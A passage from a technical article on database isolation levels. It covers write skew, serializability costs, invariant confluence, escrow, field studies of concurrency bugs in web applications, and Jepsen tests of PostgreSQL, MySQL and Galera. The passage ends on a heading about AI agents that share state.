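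Borodin also described a gap in a command that inserts a row unless one with the same key exists. The command reads the existing row to decide what to do, but leaves no marker if it writes nothing. Another transaction can then change that row without PostgreSQL detecting the conflict. When Borodin replaced the command with an ordinary read of the same row, PostgreSQL correctly aborted one of the transactions.

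### Recent measurements

In ordinary cases, isolation levels behave as the theory predicts. *TOKI* (2026), a paper about long-term memory for AI agents, tested PostgreSQL 17.10 with 30 runs of each anomaly at each level. Read committed allowed lost updates, read skew, write skew and phantoms. Snapshot isolation prevented lost updates and read skew, but only SERIALIZABLE prevented all four.

How much enforcing serializability slows a database depends heavily on the workload. Vandevoort and colleagues ran SmallBank on PostgreSQL 16.2 with 100 clients and 18,000 accounts, 20 of which received extra traffic. Running every transaction at SERIALIZABLE could halve throughput compared with the best alternative that was still serializable.

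The alternative requires a small change to WriteCheck, which now reads the two balances through updates that write back the same value. This doesn't affect the result, but it makes WriteCheck lock the savings balance, so TransactSavings can't change that balance until WriteCheck has finished. Balance can then run at snapshot isolation and the other four programs at read committed, and every history is still serializable. In the experiments, this combination caused no aborts and was almost as fast as the unsafe option of running the original programs at read committed.

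Adding such updates in the wrong place makes performance worse. With some placements, all five programs still had to run at SERIALIZABLE, and the extra writes made them slower than the unmodified versions. When most transactions were calls to Balance, the unmodified programs, with DepositChecking at read committed and the other four at SERIALIZABLE, outperformed every version that added writes to Balance.

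Zhuang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TxnSails*, found a similar mixture on PostgreSQL 15.2 with 128 clients. Their system sits between the application and the database and runs transactions at whichever isolation level it predicts will be fastest. At the weaker levels, it checks for dangerous conflicts itself. On a read-only workload, it chose snapshot isolation and was up to 4.6 times as fast as SERIALIZABLE. When clients concentrated on a few rows and seldom wrote, PostgreSQL's own SERIALIZABLE was the best choice.

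The read-only result is surprising because Ports and Grittner found no overhead in 2012 when every transaction was read-only. They tested with four clients, and PostgreSQL stops leaving markers only for transactions that the program has declared read-only in advance. The much larger loss with 128 clients may come from transactions without that declaration competing to update the table of markers. The average overhead in one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the overhead in another application, which a team can find only by measuring it.

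### Starting again after an abort

All these methods sometimes abort a harmless transaction, which the application then has to run again. Many teams use a software layer that retries automatically. The PostgreSQL wiki recommends a general retry mechanism for the whole application, because the same sequence of commands can fail at different points on different runs. This can happen because PostgreSQL places some index entries at random, and their placement affects which markers overlap.

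The application must repeat the whole transaction, including its reads and decisions. If the program for the couple's second withdrawal resent only its last write, it would take out another 100 based on a check whose result is no longer true.

PostgreSQL selects which transaction to abort so that a retry won't fail again for the same reason. When it finds anti-dependencies A → B → C, it waits until C commits and then aborts B if B is still running. The retry of B starts after C has committed, so the two no longer overlap and the same pattern can't recur. If PostgreSQL aborted A instead, a retry of A might overlap with B again and fail in the same way, so it aborts A only when both B and C have already committed.

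This doesn't work if B is part of a commit across several databases and has already been prepared, because PostgreSQL can no longer abort it. PostgreSQL has to abort A instead, and retries of A may keep failing until B finishes.

Retries can also add a lot of work when many transactions compete for one item. In *TOKI*'s tests, up to 16 writers tried to update the same value at once. One succeeded and the rest aborted, so with 16 writers, 15 had to start again. This happened under both snapshot isolation and SERIALIZABLE, because the first-updater-wins rule is enough to cause the aborts.

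Retries need particular care when a transaction does something outside the database. If a program sends a confirmation email before the transaction commits and the transaction then aborts, the email is false, and the retry may send another. The program should wait for the commit before sending the email.

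## Can an invariant be kept without serializability?

Serializability protects every invariant that the programs preserve when they run alone, but it also forbids many harmless histories. A database could allow more of these if it could identify them. Kung and Papadimitriou (1979), in *An Optimality Theory of Concurrency Control for Databases*, showed that this depends on how much information the database has about the programs and the invariant.

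### What reads and writes alone can guarantee

Kung and Papadimitriou describe concurrency control as the job of a scheduler, which receives the steps of several transactions in some order and either carries out each step immediately or delays it. They judge a scheduler by P, the set of histories it lets through without delay.

A scheduler usually has incomplete information about the application it serves. Here an application means a set of individually correct programs together with their invariant. Let K be the set of all applications that fit the scheduler's information, and let C(A) be the set of histories that preserve the invariant of application A. A scheduler that never breaks an invariant must then satisfy

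P ⊆ C(A) for every application A in K

Suppose the scheduler allows a history h that breaks the invariant of some application A in K. An adversary can run A on the scheduler and submit its steps in the order given by h. The scheduler can't distinguish A from the other applications in K, so it allows h and the invariant fails.

If the scheduler has only the number of steps in each transaction, it can safely allow only serial histories. For example, suppose the invariant is x = 0. One transaction adds 1 to x and then subtracts 1, while another doubles x. Each preserves the invariant when it runs alone. But if the doubling runs between the other transaction's two steps, x goes from 0 to 1 to 2 and ends at 1.

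Databases normally have more information, because each request names the item to read or write. Kung and Papadimitriou prove that with this information, a scheduler can allow all serializable histories but no others. For any non-serializable history, they construct an application that the history would break.

The couple's withdrawals illustrate the construction. Suppose the scheduler has only the information that both transactions read x and y, and that transaction 1 then writes x and transaction 2 writes y. The new values are f(x, y) and g(x, y), but the scheduler has no information about f and g. They could therefore be functions whose results record the whole calculation, so that two different calculations never give the same value.

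| Execution | Final x | Final y |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction 1 first | f(70, 80) | g(f(70, 80), 80) |
| Transaction 2 first | f(70, g(70, 80)) | g(70, 80) |
| Both from the same snapshot | f(70, 80) | g(70, 80) |

Now let the invariant allow exactly the states that the transactions can reach from the starting state by running one at a time, in any order and any number of times. Each transaction is then individually correct by definition. The state in the last row is not allowed, so the history breaks the invariant.

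No bank would have such an artificial rule, but a scheduler that receives only reads and writes can't rule it out. So any isolation level that allows even one non-serializable history will break some invariant of some individually correct programs, whether it uses locks, snapshots or anything else.

With more information, the scheduler can allow more:

| Information available | Histories the scheduler can safely allow |
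|---|---|
| Number of steps in each transaction | serial ones |
| Also the item each step uses | serializable ones |
| Also what each step computes | those ending in a state that the transactions could reach one at a time, perhaps with some repeated or left out |
| Also the invariant | all those that preserve it |

For example, suppose one transaction adds 1 to x and then doubles it, and another adds 1 to x between those two steps. This interleaving is not serializable if we consider only the reads and writes. But if x starts at x₀, it ends at 2(x₀ + 2), just as if the second transaction had run first, so a scheduler with information about the arithmetic could allow it.

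Kung and Papadimitriou also outline a 1976 proposal by Leslie Lamport that uses the invariant. The programmer labels each point in a program with the condition that the program's correctness proof relies on there. The scheduler carries out a step only if the step leaves the current conditions of all other transactions true. In the bank example, once transaction 1 had found that x + y > 100, the scheduler would delay transaction 2's withdrawal but could carry out a deposit immediately.

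### Changing the programs

Ordinary databases don't accept conditions of this kind. A programmer who knows the invariant can still protect it under snapshot isolation by making the transactions that threaten it write to the same item, so that the first-committer-wins rule applies to them.

Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS) who works on the distributed database Aurora DSQL, suggests adding an update that sets a balance to its current value. In the couple's case, the withdrawal from x would also write y back unchanged, and the withdrawal from y would do the same with x. Both transactions then write both rows, so only one can commit. Vandevoort and colleagues made the same kind of change to WriteCheck in SmallBank.

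SELECT FOR UPDATE has a similar effect. If each withdrawal reads both balances this way in PostgreSQL at snapshot isolation, the second has to wait for the first. Once the first changes x and commits, the second fails because a row it needs has changed since its snapshot. The programs may deadlock if they lock the rows in different orders.

With these locks, the withdrawals are safe even at read committed. *Read Committed Transactions*, part of the manual for the distributed database CockroachDB, explains that a locking read waits for any transaction that has locked the row and then returns the latest version. So the second withdrawal reads −30 and 80 and stops because the sum is too small. It doesn't need to abort and retry.

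For the eight-hour limit, there may be no assignments to lock yet, so the managers could lock or rewrite an existing row, such as the employee's record. This forces their transactions to conflict, but it also makes assignments on different days conflict unnecessarily.

A more precise repair stores the constrained total in its own row. For the eight-hour limit, each row holds the hours assigned so far to one employee on one date. Every program that adds an assignment also adds its hours to that row. Under snapshot isolation, the two managers' transactions now update the same row, so one of them aborts. If the row doesn't exist yet, both try to insert it, and a uniqueness constraint on employee and date lets only one succeed. The bank could likewise store x + y, which both withdrawals would have to update.

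Storing the total makes two deposits into different accounts conflict, because both must update it. Without the stored total, they could run concurrently. Storing it also adds the invariant that the total equals the sum of the rows it covers, so a program that changes those rows without updating the total is no longer individually correct.

In return, the original rule concerns a single row, so the designers can declare it as a constraint in almost any database. For example, they can require the stored hours to be at most 8, or the stored sum of the balances to be above zero. Without the stored total, they would need a general assertion across several rows.

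Declaring the rule isn't always enough. Suppose both managers' transactions run at read committed, and each reads a total of 0, calculates 5 and writes 5. The stored total of 5 satisfies the declared limit, but the employee has ten hours of assignments because one update was lost. If each transaction instead has the database add 5 to the current value, the second addition would bring the total to 10, so the database rejects it.

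### Proving that one invariant is safe

Some applications need none of these repairs, because no program they run can break the invariant at the isolation level they use. Lu, Bernstein and Lewis (2004), in *Correct execution of transactions at different isolation levels*, observe that many applications seem to run correctly below the serializable level, and that this depends on what the application does. In an earlier paper, *Semantic conditions for correctness at different isolation levels*, Bernstein, Lewis and Lu looked for conditions on a program's meaning that would determine whether it runs correctly at a given level. Bernstein, Gerstl and colleagues complain that people generally choose lower levels ad hoc, with no guarantee that the application will work. They also used such semantic conditions to decide which steps may interleave, much as Lamport had proposed, and measured better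 performance.

Kaki and colleagues turn the question into a logical formula for each transaction. As before, Δ is the snapshot, Δ′ is the committed state when the transaction commits, and δ is the set of its pending writes. The state after the commit, written δ ▷ Δ′, takes its values from δ for the items the transaction has written and from Δ′ for everything else. One must prove that this state satisfies the invariant for every Δ′ that the isolation level and the other programs allow.

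For the withdrawal from x, δ contains only the new value of x, which is Δ(x) − 100. Under snapshot isolation, the proof can use three facts:

1. Δ(x) + Δ(y) > 100, because the program checked this.
2. Δ′(x) + Δ′(y) > 0, because other transactions have left a valid state.
3. Δ′(x) = Δ(x), because the transaction writes x and the commit test has succeeded.

From these, one has to derive

(Δ(x) − 100) + Δ′(y) > 0

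This does not follow, and the write skew is a counterexample. With Δ(x) = 70, Δ(y) = 80 and Δ′(y) = −20, all three facts are true, but the left-hand side is −50.

If the program also writes y back unchanged, y is in δ, and the state after the commit contains Δ(x) − 100 and Δ(y). Their sum is positive by fact 1, so the repair works.

The proof can also succeed without changing the program. Suppose the bank allows withdrawals only from x, and other transactions can change y only by depositing money. Then Δ′(y) ≥ Δ(y), so the sum after the commit is at least Δ(x) + Δ(y) − 100. This is again positive, so the withdrawal is safe at snapshot isolation.

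The invariant can hold even in a history that is not serializable. Suppose the withdrawal reads balances of 70 and 80. Before it commits, another transaction deposits 20 in y, and the customer prints balances of 70 and 100. The withdrawal then commits and issues a receipt showing a remaining total of 50, calculated from the balances it read. No serial order fits both documents, because the receipt places the withdrawal before the deposit and the printout places it after. The invariant still holds, since the stored balances are −30 and 100. Static graph analysis would flag this case as dangerous because the graph contains no information about which invariant matters.

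Proofs like this can also reveal failures that a list of anomalies would miss. In Kaki and colleagues' example, two New-Order transactions from the TPC-C benchmark run at read committed. Both read 3 from the counter for the next order number, and each later increments the counter's current value, so neither addition is lost, but both orders get number 3. If one order has two lines and the other has one, the database holds three lines for order 3, and neither order's stored line count is right. Snapshot isolation prevents this because both transactions update the same counter.

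Writing such proofs by hand is laborious, and Kaki and colleagues expected this to deter developers. Their tool therefore translates programs and invariants into formulas for an automatic solver and searches for the weakest isolation level at which each transaction is safe. Mathiasen and colleagues' more recent *Reasoning about Weak Isolation Levels in Separation Logic* extends formal proof to the executable code that implements the levels. In either case, a proof about one invariant does not cover the others, and a new program can invalidate the proof by changing the data in a way it excluded.

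### Invariant confluence

Snapshot isolation still has to compare the writes of concurrent transactions before they commit. If the data is on several servers, they have to send messages and wait for replies. In *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (2014), Bailis, Fekete and colleagues calculated that conflicting transactions could run at only about 12 per second if servers in Virginia and Oregon had to agree on each commit. They asked when servers could avoid this coordination.

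In their model, each transaction works on its own copy of the data it needs and commits there. Servers later exchange their changes and combine them with a merge operation, written ⊔. Call a state reachable if the application's transactions and merges can produce it from the initial state without passing through an invalid state. The definition is then:

*A set of transactions is invariant confluent with respect to an invariant I if, for any two reachable states D₁ and D₂ with a common ancestor, D₁ ⊔ D₂ satisfies I.*

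Their main theorem concerns systems in which every copy satisfies the invariant at all times. Such a system can run a set of transactions with the following three properties if and only if the set is invariant confluent:

- No transaction waits for or communicates with another while it runs.
- Every transaction that can reach its data commits, unless it chooses to abort or would break the invariant on its own copy.
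- Once new writes stop and messages get through, all the servers hold the same data.

If the transactions are invariant confluent, each server can check the invariant on its own copy and merge later, because the merged state will also be valid. If they are not, two servers can reach valid states whose merge is invalid while the network between them is down. Each server's changes are valid on its own copy, so it has to commit them. When the connection returns, the servers must either merge into an invalid state or remain different forever.

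The bank's deposits are invariant confluent, but its withdrawals are not. Suppose the database stores the couple's sum as a counter, and a merge applies every addition and subtraction that either server has recorded. If both servers start from a valid sum s, and one accepts deposits of a while the other accepts deposits of b, the merged sum is s + a + b, which is greater than s and therefore positive. If both servers start from 150 and each accepts a withdrawal of 100, each has a valid sum of 50, but the merged sum is −50.

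With an upper limit, by contrast, two servers can independently remove assignments from an employee's day but can't independently add them, because five hours added on each server become ten when merged. Bailis and colleagues also mention a rule that a database must always contain at least one user. Two transactions that remove different users fail the test, as do the two doctors who leave the same shift.

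Several rules that databases commonly enforce do pass, depending on the operation:

| Invariant | Safe without coordination | Needs coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Values are unique | the database chooses the value, with a separate range for each server | the user chooses the value |
| Every employee's department exists | adding employees; deleting a department with all its employees | deleting only the department |
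| A balance stays above a minimum | adding to it | subtracting from it |
| A stored total matches its rows | updating the total together with the rows | |

TPC-C's transactions can preserve ten of the benchmark's twelve invariants without coordination. The other two require order numbers to be consecutive within a district. A New-Order transaction can still do most of its work without coordination if it uses a temporary identifier and obtains the real order number just before it commits. Only this last step needs coordination, and it takes place on a single server.

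Bailis and colleagues built a prototype that works this way. On eight servers, it completed up to 640,000 New-Order transactions per second, while two-phase locking in the same prototype levelled off at about 40,000. On 200 servers, it completed more than 12.7 million per second, about 25 times the best earlier result they knew of. That earlier result came from a different system on different hardware, so the 16-fold difference on eight servers is better evidence of how much coordination reduces throughput. But the eight-server test had heavy competition for a few order counters. When they spread the load over 64 times as many warehouses, throughput with locking more than doubled, to 87,000 transactions per second.

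The method requires a complete list of invariants because it doesn't protect any that are left out, whereas serializability would. Bailis and colleagues advise anyone who can't provide a complete list to use serializable transactions.

### Escrow

A withdrawal fails the confluence test because another withdrawal might happen at the same time, but both are safe if the account holds enough money to cover them. *The Escrow Transactional Method* (O'Neil, 1986) describes how a database can let both proceed in that case. The method requires declaring the item as a quantity that transactions add to and subtract from.

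A transaction asks to set aside an amount and gives a condition that the remaining quantity must satisfy. The database keeps track of the lowest and highest values that the quantity could have, depending on which of the open transactions eventually commit. It grants the request only if the condition holds in the worst case and the request doesn't endanger a condition it has already granted to someone else. In O'Neil's example, a warehouse starts with 100 units:

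| Event | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction 1 reserves 50, leaving at least 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Transaction 2 asks for 50, leaving at least 20: refused | 50 | 100 |
| Transaction 2 reserves 20, leaving at least 30 | 30 | 100 |
| Transaction 1 asks for 20 more, leaving at least 0: refused | 30 | 100 |
| Transaction 3 returns 30, leaving at most 200 | 30 | 130 |
| Transaction 1 commits | 30 | 80 |
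| Transaction 2 aborts | 50 | 80 |
| Transaction 3 commits | 80 | 80 |

The database refuses transaction 1's second request because transaction 2 is relying on at least 30 units remaining, even though the request would have met transaction 1's own condition that at least 10 remain. This is Lamport's rule applied to a simple kind of condition that the database can check with a few comparisons.

If the bank treats the couple's sum of 150 this way, the first withdrawal reduces the lowest possible sum to 50, and the database refuses the second immediately. If the sum were 300, both withdrawals would succeed at the same time. With a stored total under snapshot isolation, one of them would have to abort and retry, however much money was in the accounts. For the eight-hour limit, the database would refuse the second manager's five hours but let two managers add four hours each.

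Additions and subtractions give the same answer in any order, so the result is the same as in some serial order. A database that handled the requests as ordinary reads and writes couldn't use this property.

An older IBM system, Fast Path, also allowed many transactions to change one quantity, but it tested the conditions again at commit, so a transaction could still fail then. Under escrow, a granted request can't fail later for lack of stock. This guarantee is useful for transactions that stay open a long time, for instance while a person makes a decision.

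Servers can also divide a quantity among themselves in advance. If two branches each hold half of the couple's 150, either can pay out less than 75 without contacting the other, and the sum stays positive. A withdrawal of 100 needs coordination, because one branch must first obtain part of the other's share. Whittaker and Hellerstein (2018), in *Interactive Checks for Coordination Avoidance*, built a tool that checks invariant confluence and can handle escrow. They also generalized invariant confluence so that data that fails the test needs only a little coordination. This gave up to ten times the throughput of keeping all copies strictly in step when there was little competition for the data, and about the same when there was more.

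### Which level should be the default?

All these methods require someone to know the invariant and find the programs that could break it. People who build databases disagree about whether the default isolation level should rely on someone doing this.

Brooker (2024), in *Snapshot Isolation vs Serializability*, argues that snapshot isolation is the right default for most applications, provided that each snapshot is up to date. A database has to check what transactions read to enforce serializability, but only what they write to enforce snapshot isolation, and most applications read far more than they write. A single query can read thousands of rows. Under serializability, programmers therefore have to be careful about what their transactions read, or the transactions will often wait or abort. Brooker objects that isolation is supposed to free programmers from thinking about concurrency, but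 serializability makes them think about it again for the sake of performance. For the few transactions where write skew matters, programmers can prevent it with FOR UPDATE or an extra write.

Brooker acknowledges that this framing of the choice comes from optimistic validation. Serializable snapshot isolation aborts fewer transactions, but it still has to track reads, and the overhead of doing so varied widely in the PostgreSQL measurements. In a write-up of a later talk by Brooker, *AWS re:Invent 2025*, the overhead similarly depends on the workload. Serializability may have no more overhead than snapshot isolation when an application mostly writes, but much more when it mostly reads.

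Jaffray (2022), in *What write skew looks like*, published by Cockroach Labs, focuses more on the work of checking programs. Like Ports and Grittner, Jaffray argues for serializability because it lets programmers check each transaction alone. At a weaker isolation level, 50 programs would require checking 1,275 pairs, including each program paired with itself, and the read-only anomaly shows that checking pairs is not always enough. Jaffray suspects that people don't do this work in practice.

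CockroachDB uses SERIALIZABLE by default but also offers READ COMMITTED, mainly for applications that need fewer retries or were written for that level on another database. Cockroach Labs recommends against switching an application that already runs well at SERIALIZABLE.

*Postgres as an isolation reference model*, a programmer's blog post, largely agrees with Brooker. Its author uses snapshot isolation with locks when the invariant concerns existing rows, but SERIALIZABLE when it depends on rows that may not exist yet. This division is sensible if the team knows its invariants. If it doesn't, Jaffray's argument seems stronger, because a forgotten lock under snapshot isolation lets both transactions commit without an error. Too many aborts under SERIALIZABLE, by contrast, show up as errors and delays, which the team can measure and fix.

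## How often do these failures happen in real applications?

No one has counted how often weak isolation corrupts data in practice, though a count would help settle the debate over default isolation levels. Counting is difficult because a violation usually produces no error, and the database often has no record of the broken rule. Researchers have instead searched the code and logs of deployed applications for transactions that could interfere with one another, and tried to trigger the failures on test systems. They found many faults, but most were lost updates or missing transactions, and few were write skew.

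### Two systems at IIT Bombay

The best field evidence about snapshot isolation itself comes from two systems in use at IIT Bombay, an engineering university in India. Jorwekar, Fekete and colleagues analysed them in *Automating the Detection of Snapshot Isolation Anomalies* (2007). One handled course registration, grades and transcripts on PostgreSQL, and the other handled bills, payments and payroll on Oracle. At the time, both databases provided only snapshot isolation at their SERIALIZABLE level.

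Their tool automates the static test for dangerous structures. It sorts the SQL commands in a log into distinct transaction programs and draws an arrow wherever one program reads a column that another writes. For the academic system, they logged one day of live use and added seasonal transactions such as registration. For the financial system, they ran a set of test transactions by hand.

At first, nearly every program looked like a possible pivot, because two programs can use the same column but different rows. The tool then ruled out those it could show were harmless. Most of these update the row they read, so first-committer-wins protects them. Others create an identifier by adding one to the highest existing number. If two transactions pick the same number, the database rejects the second because identifiers must be unique.

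| | Academic system | Financial system |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct transaction programs | 26 | 34 |
| Possible pivots at first | 25 | 34 |
| Possible pivots after the automatic checks | 9 | 28 |
| Confirmed pivots | 2 | 2 |

Jorwekar and colleagues note that the financial system may contain more pivots, because they did not have its full code and many of its queries were too complex for the tool.

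The financial system's end-of-day job was one of the programs that needed fixing. It adds up the bills paid and the money received that day, then moves the records to a history table. A payment that arrives while the job is running can cause the same problem as the shop's late receipt.

Financial auditors twice found problems in the university's accounts. The researchers traced one to a snapshot isolation anomaly and the other to a transaction that began or ended in the wrong place. They also found a trigger that failed to enforce its rule because it read from the same old snapshot as the transaction that fired it. But they judged some of the anomalies they found so unlikely that the university could ignore them.

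### How violations grow with load

*Quantifying Isolation Anomalies* (Fekete, Goldrei and Pérez Asenjo, 2009) measures how often an invariant breaks in an artificial application. Each record has two numbers, A and B, whose sum must stay between 0 and 99. Every transaction reads both numbers, then adds 50 to the sum if it is below 50 and subtracts 50 otherwise. One program makes the change in A, another makes it in B, and a third splits it between them. Each program keeps the sum in range when it runs alone, but two transactions that start from the same sum can move it by 100, which takes it out of range.

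Under snapshot isolation, this happens only when one transaction changes A and the other changes B, because any other pair writes a common number and one of them aborts. The expected number of violations per transaction is then roughly

(n − 1) × (F²/H) × 2ab

Here n is the number of clients, a and b are the shares of transactions that change only A and only B, F is the share of transactions that use a small set of popular records, and H is the number of records in that set. F²/H is therefore the chance that two transactions pick the same popular record.

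In one experiment, 10 clients sent 90 percent of their transactions to 500 popular records and ran the three programs equally often. The formula gives 9 × (0.81/500) × (2/9) = 0.00324, or about one violation in 300 transactions. A similar formula for read committed predicts about one in 90. The predictions were within 20 percent of the measured rates in almost every experiment. Serializable transactions produced no violations.

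These rates are probably much higher than most applications would see. The transactions lasted about 0.6 seconds, and each client started a new one as soon as the last had finished. Clients that spend most of their time idle would cause far fewer violations. But violations should increase with load in a similar way in other applications. With n clients, the rate per transaction grows in proportion to n − 1. If throughput keeps pace, the number of transactions grows in proportion to n, so going from 2 clients to 20 multiplies the violations per hour by 190. A team that tests with a few users can therefore easily miss a fault that will appear on a busy day.

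A stronger isolation level does not always reduce violations. In some runs, transactions waited 900 milliseconds between reading A and reading B, then wrote their change 100 milliseconds later. When most transactions changed B, snapshot isolation produced more violations than read committed. At read committed, the late read of B often returned another transaction's change, whereas snapshot isolation returned the old value. The researchers had to tune the settings carefully to get this result and do not claim that it occurs in realistic applications.

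### Rules that the framework checks

Many web developers leave much of the database work to a framework such as Rails. They list rules in the application's code, such as that every email address must be unique, and the framework checks them before saving data. In *Feral Concurrency Control*, Bailis and colleagues (2015) studied 67 Rails applications and found that developers used such checks much more often than transactions. *Feral Concurrency Control* also covers six other frameworks.

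The framework checks that an email address is unique by searching for a row with that address, and inserts the new row if it finds none. If two people register with the same address at once, both rows can be inserted, for the same reason that the two managers could exceed the eight-hour limit. Snapshot isolation would not prevent this, but declaring the column unique in the database would.

Bailis and colleagues used invariant confluence to work out which checks are safe when requests overlap. They found that 86.9 percent of the uses of Rails' built-in checks are safe if an application only inserts rows, but only 36.6 percent are safe if it also deletes them. Deletions matter because many rules require a related row to exist, such as an employee's department. The remaining checks could fail, but these percentages don't show how often any of them did.

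### Attacks on online shops

An attacker can create the concurrency that an application normally lacks. In March 2014, someone sent thousands of simultaneous requests to Flexcoin, a Bitcoin exchange, to move coins from one account to another. The requests overdrew the sending account before the exchange updated its balance. The attacker repeated this with other accounts and withdrew the coins. Flexcoin lost all the Bitcoins it stored and shut down.

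Warszawski and Bailis (2017), in *ACIDRain*, looked for similar weaknesses in 12 popular e-commerce packages, which together ran on more than two million websites. They logged the SQL commands that each package sent during ordinary shopping. A tool then searched for dependency cycles that could form if the same requests overlapped. It reported a median of 726 suspicious pairs of operations per package, or 37 after they limited the search to data that mattered for three invariants. They then tried to break these invariants on their own test installations:

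- The stock count is never negative and matches the orders. They broke this in nine packages.
- Nobody can spend a gift voucher more often than its limit allows. They broke this in eight.
- Customers pay for everything in their order. They broke this in five.

Only one package, Spree, withstood all the attacks. In the attack on the third invariant, a customer pays for a pen and adds a laptop to the cart during checkout. The program reads the cart once to calculate the price and again to list the items. If the customer adds the laptop between the two reads, the shop sends both items but charges only for the pen.

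Of the 22 vulnerabilities, 17 occurred because the developers used no transaction or left part of the work outside it. No isolation level can fix these, because the operations that belong together are not in the same transaction. Magento's developers, for example, locked the stock row before changing it, but they had already checked the stock outside the transaction. Of the other five, four were lost updates and one was a phantom. Snapshot isolation would have prevented the lost updates, so only the phantom could be a form of write skew.

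Warszawski and Bailis did not attack live shops, whose owners may have fixed some of the faults. They also had to add a 200-millisecond delay between the application and the database for eight of the attacks. But when they reported the stock problem to Magento's developers, a user replied that a product's stock in a real shop had fallen to −14 after a sale. Users of the packages had already reported four of the vulnerabilities, but as data corruption rather than security problems.

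### Locks that developers build themselves

Some developers see the danger and write their own protection. For *Ad Hoc Transactions in Web Applications* (2022), Tang, Wang and colleagues spent five person-years studying eight popular open-source applications. They found 91 places where the application coordinated database operations with its own locks or version checks.

Developers can have good reasons to do this. A forum user may open a post in one request and save an edit several minutes later, and keeping a database transaction open that long would be impractical. Ten of the 91 cases spanned several requests like this. Another eight had to coordinate the database with something outside it, such as files or a second data store.

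But 53 of the 91 cases were faulty, and 28 could have serious consequences, such as overcharging customers or selling goods that were out of stock. *Many Faces of Ad Hoc Transactions* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a shorter version of the study, counts 69 separate faults in those 53 cases, including 49 in the locks and version checks or in how developers used them. In Spree, some commands lock a row outside any transaction, so the database releases the lock as soon as the command finishes. The social network Mastodon uses locks that expire after a fixed time, even if the work is not finished, so deleted posts can reappear in followers' timelines.

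Another 16 faults came from coordinating too few operations. For example, Spree takes locks when a request asks for a web page, but not when a request for the same action asks for data in another format, so the two can interfere with each other. The last four faults were in the handling of failures.

Tang and colleagues found their cases by searching for words such as "lock" and "concurrency", so their sample covers places where developers had already thought about the problem. More than half of those were still wrong. The study can't measure how much code is unprotected because nobody recognised the danger. Automatic tools find only some of this code, and Chen, Kwon and Lee (2025) write in *RACEDB* that existing tools often fall short because these races depend on how the application's logic and the database interact.

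### Do databases deliver the level they name?

An application can also fail because the database does not provide the promised isolation. Jepsen has tested more than two dozen databases and related systems since 2013. Its checker, Elle, looks for dependency cycles using only the requests that clients sent and the responses they received.

Drawing the arrows requires knowing the order of an item's versions, which a database does not normally expose. In Jepsen's tests, each item is a list, and transactions append distinct numbers to it. If a client reads [4, 9], then 4 was there before 9, and Elle can look up which transaction added each number. A read therefore shows the earlier versions as well as the latest one, so Elle can work out the dependencies and search for cycles.

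Kingsbury (2025), in *Amazon RDS for PostgreSQL 17.4*, used this approach on PostgreSQL clusters that Amazon manages for its customers. Jaffray (2025), in *How To Understand That Jepsen Report*, explains one of the cycles, which involves two lists, here P and Q:

- Transaction 1 adds 9 to P.
- Transaction 2 reads P as [4, 9] but does not see 11 in Q.
- Transaction 3 adds 11 to Q.
- Transaction 4 adds 3 to Q and reads it as [11, 3], but does not see 9 in P.

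With double arrows for anti-dependencies, the cycle is

1 → 2 ⇒ 3 → 4 ⇒ 1

The cycle shows that the history is not serializable. Snapshot isolation allows some non-serializable histories, but Theorem 2.1 requires every cycle under snapshot isolation to contain two consecutive anti-dependencies. The two in this cycle are not consecutive, so the cluster also violated snapshot isolation. Transaction 2 saw the change to P but not the change to Q, while transaction 4 saw the change to Q but not the change to P. No single order of commits could have produced both snapshots, an anomaly called a long fork.

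Kingsbury found the anomaly in healthy clusters and in every version tested, from 13.15 to 17.4. AWS replied in *Understanding transaction visibility in PostgreSQL clusters with read replicas* that the anomaly relates to the order in which committed transactions become visible. Standard PostgreSQL behaves the same way, and its developers had discussed the behaviour since at least 2013. AWS said it was working with them to propose a fix.

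The fault Jepsen found in PostgreSQL 12.3 in 2020 was different, because it affected the SERIALIZABLE level on a single server. Other products have problems at weaker levels. In *MySQL 8.0.34*, Alvaro and Kingsbury (2023) confirmed that MySQL's REPEATABLE READ allows lost updates, which had surprised Warszawski and Bailis in their attacks. Alvaro and Kingsbury also found that a MySQL transaction could see some of another transaction's changes and later miss others.

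A more recent case concerns Galera Cluster, which keeps copies of a MariaDB database on several servers. MariaDB's documentation places the cluster's isolation between repeatable read and serializable. The bug report *Galera*, on MariaDB's tracker, describes a March 2026 test in which the cluster produced a cycle with only one anti-dependency when the test paused some of the database's processes. Neither repeatable read nor snapshot isolation allows such a cycle.

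This kind of checker can prove that a database violated its guarantee in a particular run, but a run without cycles doesn't prove that the database is correct. Jepsen designs its workloads to provoke anomalies, so its findings don't show how often customers encounter them.

### Is write skew too rare to matter?

The studies of applications partly support the view that write skew is a minor problem. At most one of the 22 vulnerabilities in the e-commerce packages was a form of it. Many transactions update the rows they read, and uniqueness rules catch some of the remaining conflicts. Low traffic also makes conflicts less likely. *Understanding Weak Isolation Is a Serious Problem* suggests that anomalies may not arise in applications where transactions seldom compete for the same data. Warszawski and Bailis point out that for many businesses, even a few transactions per second would mean enormous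 sales.

Not every anomaly matters. In *IsoBugView*, Ripberger, Gan and colleagues (2022) ran TPC-C at read committed and found that its Stock-Level program could combine a new order number with old order lines. The benchmark allows this because it does not require Stock-Level to be serializable. Sometimes a business even prefers to let its own rule be broken. The developers of Broadleaf, an e-commerce package, decided to let customers use a voucher in several orders at once because rejecting an order at checkout would annoy them.

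However, the e-commerce results are a poor guide to applications that use transactions properly. Most of the packages' code failed because it didn't, so snapshot isolation could not make any difference. If developers put that code into transactions at snapshot isolation, write skew could still occur. The university's systems ran at snapshot isolation, and one of the anomalies left an error in the accounts.

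Low traffic is also weak protection for a service on the public internet, because an attacker can deliberately send concurrent requests, as happened to Flexcoin. Even without an attacker, a sale or a registration deadline can bring many users at once.

Write skew probably happens more often than the known cases indicate. It produces no error, so someone has to compare the data with the rule to find it, and the result may not look wrong. A stock of −14 is obviously impossible, but a daily total that leaves out one payment looks like any other total. The university learned of its errors because auditors examined the accounts, but few applications have anyone checking their other rules this way. Later changes can also hide the evidence. If a third doctor joins the empty shift an hour later, the table satisfies the rule again, even though the shift had no doctor for that hour.

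Write skew is probably rarer than lost updates and missing transactions, but none of these studies measured how often it happens in live systems. A team with limited time should therefore first check that operations that belong together are in the same transaction, because a stricter isolation level can't protect operations left outside it.

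## Do AI agents that share state fail in the same way, and what prevents it?

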